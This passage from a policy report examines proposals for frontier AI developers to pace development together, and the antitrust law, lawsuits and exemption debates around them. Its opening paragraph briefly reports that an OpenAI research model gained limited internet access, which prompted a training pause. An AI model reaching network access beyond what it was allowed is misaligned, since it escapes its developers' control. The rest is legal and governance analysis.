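OpenAI's pauses were the only actions in the middle column that stopped any development. In August the company halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in its November article *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

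OpenAI paused alone both times because of what its own models had done or might do, and no other company has announced a matching pause. The September pause came eight days after Altman agreed with Amodei, but OpenAI attributed it to the research model's internet access. The pause was still in force when Brockman signed the accord on 29 September. OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its developer conference the same day, since a company that stops training can still sell its existing models.

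No company has announced that it slowed down because a rival did. OpenAI did give up a commercial opportunity. Altman told Fortune in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic continued with its own stock market listing.

Anthropic matched an OpenAI disclosure without any agreement between them. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, and described this as "responding in kind". As with their tests of each other's models in 2025, both companies could see the exchange immediately and neither had to delay a model.

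### The charge of regulatory capture

On the evening Amodei published his first essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping its own regulation to serve its interests. Axios reported in December that Sacks had used the same term for the November plan.

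Karpf suspects self-interest too, but wants a stronger government. On this view, Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and argues that the industry shouldn't design its own oversight.

Amodei had expected the accusation. In the first essay, he says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. In the second, he describes the company's voluntary steps as proof that it believes in its principles, and calls for a law that would apply to Anthropic as well. Stanton reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

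The charge of capture fits some of the five principles better than others. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators cost little for a company that already has them, while a smaller competitor would have to start from nothing. A speed limit or a capability cap would hold back the leader most and give those behind time to catch up. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf believes, it would lose more from the fourth and fifth principles than any rival. A law that kept the first three and dropped the last two would look much more like capture.

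Sacks's dare is a poor test of motives, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will refuse to do so alone. The dare also leaves out the legal risk that companies might run by agreeing on a slower pace without the government.

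## Antitrust law and the charge of collusion

Four paying AI subscribers sued four AI developers on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, accusing them in *Buist v. Anthropic* of illegally agreeing to slow down. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. A joint pause or a capability cap restricts competition on purpose, so the pacts that would restrain developers most are also the most likely to be illegal.

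### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The ban also covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to stop training its models doesn't break section 1, even if a rival notices and independently does the same.

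Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because they nearly always hurt customers. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants can't argue that they had a good reason for it.

Courts weigh most other agreements for their effects, under the "rule of reason", usually in three steps:

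1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Rule-of-reason cases are slow, expensive and hard for plaintiffs to win, so the choice of test often settles the outcome. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se offences as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. Customers can sue for three times what they lost, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum, with no right to make the others pay a share.

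A classic cartel limits output to raise prices. AI companies compete largely on model quality, so an agreement to improve models more slowly hurts customers in a similar way, even if prices stay the same. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. With competition, next year's model would have been worth $25 a month to the subscriber, but under the agreement it is worth only $22. The subscriber is $3 a month worse off, just as if the price had risen by $3.

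A pact may also make the subscriber and everyone else safer, which is its purpose in the race models. But the rule of reason compares harms and benefits to competition, and a lower risk of disaster for the public isn't obviously either.

### Whether safety is a defence

The Supreme Court faced a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason does not support a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that only Congress could make an exception for potentially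 dangerous goods and services, since this would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The argument for a joint pause is uncomfortably similar. It holds that competition makes developers cut corners, so they should compete less. A court that strictly followed the engineers' case would not need to ask how likely an AI disaster was.

The decision leaves an opening, because the Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes regulate and promote competition. Askell and colleagues argue that customers can't judge how safe an AI system is. If developers agreed on a common test and published the results, customers could compare models on safety, and developers would have a new reason to compete on it. That argument supports shared evaluation well, but it gives much less support to a pause, which doesn't help anyone compare products.

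Regulators have also treated agreements to slow technical progress as collusion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group.

Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler all sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that neutralises nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The European Commission concluded that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about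 €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel that restricted only technical development, not prices or market shares. A capability cap would also be an agreement to leave available technology unused. But the carmakers' agreement made the public less safe, and a cap is meant to do the opposite, so the case leaves open how the Commission would treat a sincere safety pact. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no concern, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

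### The European rule and its exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains a general exemption, in its third paragraph. Companies that rely on it have to show that their agreement meets four conditions:

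- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
- It doesn't let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

A joint pause might do reasonably well on the condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society at large count if customers in the market make up a substantial part of those who gain. Chatbot subscribers would also gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The parties would have more trouble proving that milder measures, such as better security or agreed safeguards, would not work. A pause among all the leading developers might also fail the last condition, on preserving competition, although they would still compete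 for customers using their existing models.

The parties must judge all this themselves, since the Commission no longer approves such agreements in advance. If they judge wrongly, they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

The 2023 guidelines make it easier for companies to cooperate on sustainability standards, which can cover pollution, human rights and animal welfare, among other things. Companies that meet certain conditions run little antitrust risk. For example, nobody may force a company to join, and members must stay free to go beyond the standard. An agreed minimum of AI safeguards could be written to meet both conditions, but a ceiling on capability restricts members differently, because they can't choose to exceed it.

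British law has a nearly identical ban and exemption. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA will count the benefit to all British consumers, not only to those who buy the product, and it invites companies to discuss their plans with it first. The same treatment would suit AI safety agreements, but the guidance doesn't cover them.

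Neither authority appears to have published a view on a pact to slow AI. The closest they have come is a joint statement on generative AI that they signed with the American agencies in July 2024. In it, they promised to scrutinize closely any claim that making AI products work together would mean sacrificing privacy or security. This is a different justification for restricting competition, but the authorities were evidently prepared to doubt it.

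### Buist v. Anthropic

According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini who live in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind Grok. They filed in the federal court for northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

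The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their deal in the open, whereas lawyers in price-fixing cases usually look for secret meetings. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer. The essay called for "industry-wide coordination" and suggested that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs treat the posts in which Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed on the same day as the acceptances. Two days later, Altman added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

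The plaintiffs also allege that part of the deal was private. They point to the July employees' statement, which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and to a working group of company representatives that they say has met regularly since then. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind but didn't mention SpaceXAI, so the claim against SpaceXAI seems to rest mostly on Musk's post.

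In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) describes the request for a waiver as central to the case. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs say no such waiver exists and cite the exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

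This evidence is weaker than it first looks. Companies that plan a cartel don't normally ask for permission in public, and Amodei asked for permission to talk, not to pause. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) gives Altman's full sentence, which is about starting "the work of providing this confidence". In context, that could mean showing that each company's models are safe, which OpenAI could do without slowing anything.

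The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial. They claim that subscribers are paying a "quality-adjusted overcharge" because the price stays the same while models improve more slowly. If 10 million subscribers each lost the $3 a month from the earlier invented example, a year's loss would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion when tripled. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown hasn't yet shown up in any product, because development takes months, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

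The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its AI development on its own, and the Associated Press reports that they don't object to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. They also don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, treats the danger as a reason for public rules, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

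By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies with the complaint, and none had responded in court. No judge had certified a class or ruled on whether the companies had made an agreement. None of the companies had commented to the Associated Press by the time it reported the suit. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

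The main dispute will probably be whether the companies had an agreement. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court held that each had joined a conspiracy by taking part in a scheme it knew the others had been invited to join. The companies can cite *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which requires a plaintiff to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just similar behaviour that each company might have chosen alone.

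The facts so far seem to favour the companies, since their executives' posts set no terms and no company has announced a slowdown in response to a rival's. The companies can also argue that they were campaigning for government action, which antitrust law generally protects. Their private talks are more awkward for them, because nobody outside knows what they discussed. If the case gets past the first motions, the plaintiffs can demand documents about those talks.

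The companies' best defence is therefore that they haven't made a safety pact. An executive who publicly said one existed would help the plaintiffs, so companies have a reason to keep even a harmless understanding vague, though that makes it hard to verify.

### How the law treats each kind of pact

**Shared evaluation** is the safest of the three. It doesn't limit any company's output, and courts would almost certainly judge it under the rule of reason. The risk is that the companies also learn other things about each other. A developer that discovers its rival's next model is six months away may compete less hard, even without an agreement to do so. Antitrust lawyers worry about this effect when competitors exchange information, but in the race models it is sometimes a benefit. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of the problem because it covered only public models.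 Embedded evaluators could reduce the problem for unreleased models.

**A joint pause** carries the most antitrust risk. Prosecutors could argue that a shared halt to training and releases, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, limits output and deserves per se treatment. The companies would reply that judges reserve per se treatment for familiar kinds of agreement and have never seen one like this. That might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to identify a benefit to competition, the same problem as in the engineers' case.

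A short pause that covered one dangerous ability and ended when each developer fixed its own model would be easier to defend than an open-ended halt to training. A pause would also be easier to defend if the developers had first tried a less restrictive measure.

**A capability cap** limits quality directly and looks most like the German carmakers' agreement, though its wording could change the analysis. A rule of "no model above this level" is a ceiling for everybody. Adding "without these safeguards" brings the rule closer to a safety standard, since a company that works faster on the safeguards can still get ahead. OpenAI's November proposal includes this kind of condition. But if the safeguards were so demanding that no company could meet them for years, a court might well treat the standard as a ceiling.

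Using a go-between, such as the shared auditor in one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, wouldn't solve the antitrust problem, because US courts disregard the go-between when deciding whether rivals have colluded. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us got several toy makers to promise to limit what they sold to discount clubs, and each was willing only if its competitors did the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. A safety pact also relies on companies making promises on the condition that their competitors do the same.

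The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can use its own statute against a company that invites a rival to collude, without proving that the rival agreed. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A safety policy that publicly offers to slow down if competitors do runs some risk of the same charge, although it would be much easier to justify than an offer about prices.

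Antitrust law also makes an illegal pact easier to break. A court won't enforce an illegal contract, so the penalties in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement would be worthless if a court found the agreement unlawful. A company that wants to leave can cheat, but it can also report its partners to the authorities and escape punishment, as Daimler did. Leniency programmes like this were designed to make cartels unstable, and they would do the same to an illegal safety pact.

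The legal risk may also stop companies from signing. In the invented race between two developers, each expects 47.5 from keeping the pact and 35 from racing, so the pact is worth 12.5 to each. If losing an antitrust case would lower a developer's payoff by 40, a chance of losing above about 31% would outweigh that gain.

### The lawful ways to cooperate

Several legal routes already exist, and they protect different things.

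| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards body | The body itself, which gets the rule of reason and, after notifying the government, pays only single damages | The member companies |
| Joint research venture | The members, on the same terms | Limits on research outside the venture |
| Justice Department review letter | Companies that want to know whether the department would sue over a plan | Suits by customers, states and foreign authorities |
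| Government mandate | Companies that do what the law requires of them | Anything they agree among themselves beyond it |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress chooses | Liability abroad, and under state law unless Congress overrides it |

US courts usually accept industry standards that come from a fair and open process, but they are less tolerant when competitors capture that process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic conduit. They claimed that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could face similar suspicion if smaller developers had no say in it. A standards body also needs openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal to qualify for the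 protection in the table.

The 1984 law on joint research would suit companies that wanted to build evaluation tools together. It wouldn't cover a joint pause, because it doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect the venture's secrets.

Companies can request a review letter quickly and learn from it what the Justice Department currently intends. The letter doesn't bind a court, so it wouldn't have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing. Response times also vary. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days, so a fast channel for AI safety requests is at least possible.

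A mandate protects developers better, since companies that obey a rule aren't making an agreement with each other. If Congress passed Amodei's proposed waiting period, each developer would have to comply. Encouragement from officials protects them far less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and gone along with their scheme to prop up prices, and the Supreme Court held that this was no defence. The White House accord therefore wouldn't protect the companies if they used its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, even though President Trump signed it too.

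Congress has written narrow antitrust exemptions before. A 2015 cybersecurity law let companies share information about digital threats, initially for ten years. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that a government agency sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive plan would work, and officials must supervise the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to coordinate medical supplies. The act may be the closest thing in current law to a ready-made legal basis for a joint pause, though only an administration that wanted a pause would use it.

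None of these American routes protects a company in Europe. A pact between American developers that affected customers in the EU would still have to satisfy Article 101.

### Whether to grant a waiver

Researchers saw the conflict between antitrust law and safety cooperation well before the lawsuit. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examined a range of proposals for cooperation between AI developers, identified where they might conflict with competition law, mainly the EU's, and suggested ways to design the cooperation so that it stays lawful. Alaga and Schuett also counted antitrust law among the obstacles to coordinated pausing. Both papers treat the conflict as a problem to solve in advance, which is easier than defending a pact after a lawsuit has been filed.

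In August 2026, Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Senators had sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year, as Gold reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption was in force when the subscribers sued.

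The companies have apparently asked for much more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said much the same on 15 September. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations could keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

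Even a sincere company can't easily dispel his suspicion. A pause among the leaders gives outsiders time to catch up, so it lasts only if some rule restrains them too. A company that honestly wants a safe slowdown therefore needs both the exemption and the regulation, and so does a company that wants a protected market. Their requests would look the same except in their terms, such as whether the pause ended at a fixed date, whether it bound the leaders more tightly than newcomers, and whether the companies were allowed to discuss prices or products.

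In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request as a ruse, but they don't oppose safety talks and propose a way to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is friendlier to the companies in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* but also doubts that the waiver is as necessary as the debate suggests. Miller argues that existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, already leave considerable room for collective safety work.

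For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat rival AI developers who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. The specialists mostly agreed that the companies don't need an exemption, and the most common answer also welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as review letters. One respondent wanted those letters to be prompt, and warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had stood since 2000.

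A third respondent thought that even offering to weigh safety against competition goes too far. This respondent read the engineers' case to mean that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to do so, and warned that if they did it for AI, they would soon be asked to do the same for other social goals. This is a serious objection to letting the FTC approve a joint pause. It is also an argument for a law, because if the objection is right, only Congress could decide that the danger justifies less competition. Most of the respondents, however, do not trust Congress to make that decision.

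The sceptics seem to be right about shared evaluation and common safety tests, for which guidance or a review letter would probably be enough. But the existing routes either don't cover a joint pause or a hard cap, or depend on a government that wants one. In September Trump was publicly rejecting calls for regulation, so the companies had little prospect of a mandate or of a sponsor under the Defense Production Act.

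### Competition authorities in the games

None of the published strategy games appears to include a competition authority. The closest thing in Intelligence Rising is the soft power contest that represents a company's lawsuits against nationalisation, but two companies can agree to limit their research without a dice roll. The officials in RAND's exercises could in principle raise antitrust law, but nobody plays a company, so there is no pact for them to judge.

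Pacts are easier to sign in the games than in reality partly because the games leave out antitrust law. Players also can't betray a pact by reporting it, as Daimler did. Company teams rarely made pacts even without legal risk, but that doesn't explain why real companies have made so few. Real executives may want a pause but hold back on their lawyers' advice, while the players could have had one whenever they liked and mostly preferred to race.

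The omission matters for governments as well, because a real administration can give companies permission to cooperate, which they can't give each other. In the games, American officials often had to offer favours such as lighter regulation to get companies to cooperate, and an antitrust waiver would have been a smaller concession.

Designers could add antitrust law to a game with one extra rule. After companies sign a pact, the facilitator rolls a die each round, and a court suspends the pact on a 6. A pact that had to last four rounds would survive about 48% of the time, or about 20% if a 5 also suspended it. The American government could use a policy action to grant an exemption that cancels the roll, and Chinese companies might not face the roll. Comparing games with and without the exemption would show whether companies with permission to pause together did so.
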